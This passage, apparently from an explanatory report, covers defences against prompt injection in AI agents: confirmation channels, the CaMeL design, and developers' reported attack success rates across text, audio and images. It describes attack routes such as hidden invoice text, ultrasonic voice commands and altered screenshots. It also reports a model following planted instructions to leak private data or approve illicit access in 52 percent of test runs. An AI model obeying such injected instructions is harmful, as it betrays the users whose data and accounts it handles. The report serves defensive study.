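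The user's approval should arrive through a channel the attacker can't reach. A loudspeaker that gives a voice agent an order can also play a spoken "yes", which is why Carlini and colleagues considered a changing audio challenge in 2016. A button on a phone's screen is safer against attacks that use only sound. For an agent that operates a computer, a confirmation box on the same screen is weak because the agent might be able to click it. A message to the user's phone would avoid this if the agent can't control the phone.

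The confirmation should show the recipient, amount or file taken directly from the tool call. If the model describes the action in its own words, an attack that has already influenced its response may also influence the description.

### Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides an agent's work between two language models. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the planner never receives output from tools or outside agents, and a quarantined model handles that output but makes no decisions.

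Suppose a user asks an agent to find the delivery date in a voicemail, add it to the calendar and email it to a flatmate. A system built this way would work as follows:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a short program that contains those steps. It never receives the voicemail.
2. The quarantined model processes the voicemail and returns a date. It can't call any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, such as one that forbids sending bank data to an address found in a voicemail.

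The caller can still order the agent to forward bank statements, but the program has no step for forwarding them, so nobody has to recognise the order as malicious. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, checking where the data in each call came from is also stricter than ordinary permissions, which would let an agent that may send email send any email.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. CaMeL typically used almost three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive to run. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, the programs use a restricted form of Python, but features such as dynamic types and error handling make it difficult to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper recommends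 a stricter language designed for such proofs.

The planner can't respond to information it never receives. This is a problem for requests such as "do what Anna asks in her email", where the user wants outside text to determine the next step. A developer could have the agent ask the user to confirm each new step, but frequent questions would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the data is true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes attacks on an agent's control flow, which give it a different task, from attacks on its data flow, which leave the task unchanged but supply false content. A caller could still give the wrong delivery date, and hidden text in an invoice could change an account number. A policy could prevent the invoice attack by accepting payment details only from the user's own records.

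AgentDojo uses text, so CaMeL's results do not measure how well it handles sound or pictures. The design should extend to recordings and photographs the user supplies as content, because the quarantined model could process those instead of text. If an AudioHijack recording made that model write a tool call, the model would return the call as data and no software would run it. The attack could still corrupt a summary or an extracted date.

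CaMeL doesn't protect against an attacker's speech in a live voice request. It treats the user's request as trusted, so the planner would include an ultrasonic or overlapping command in its program. A defence such as voice separation would have to stop the command before it reaches the planner.

Agents that operate a computer are another difficult case, because they choose each click from the latest screenshot and CaMeL's planner can't receive screenshots. The planner could set the general steps and let the quarantined model find the right button. An altered screenshot might then redirect a click without changing the plan, so the software would need a separate check on what the button does.

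### What developers report about their models

OpenAI reports in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in its automated tests, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained the model against attacks generated by another model, GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that indirect injections can arrive through emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories or tool responses.

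At the newer rate, about two in 1,000 similar attacks would succeed. An attacker who can try repeatedly has better odds than this average rate. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Failure rates also vary between tests. OpenAI tested agents on a simulated message board that encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52 percent of runs, although its average failure rate on indirect injections was below 4 percent. GPT-6 Astra never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke failures, so the 52 percent figure does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

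OpenAI's injection results cover coding, tools and computer use, but do not give separate rates for audio or images. The system card's vision section measures whether the model responds safely when users make harmful requests that combine text and pictures, not whether it follows instructions that a third party hides in an image.

Anthropic has also reported very low attack success rates. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the company reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the true success rate were 2 percent, 129 independent trials would produce no successes about one time in 14. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 5.5 percent for the older Opus 4.8. The two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so these rates do not establish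 that Opus 5 is safer than GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every reported injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released a newer model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these results don't describe its latest system.

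Outside researchers have tested Google's models on individual channels. *Piggybacking on Perception* used overlapping speech, and *Repeat-After-Me* used text in pictures. Both attacks succeeded in most trials, but the models had no added defences, so the rates can't be compared directly with the other companies' averages. They still show why a developer building a voice agent needs results for speech rather than a single injection score.
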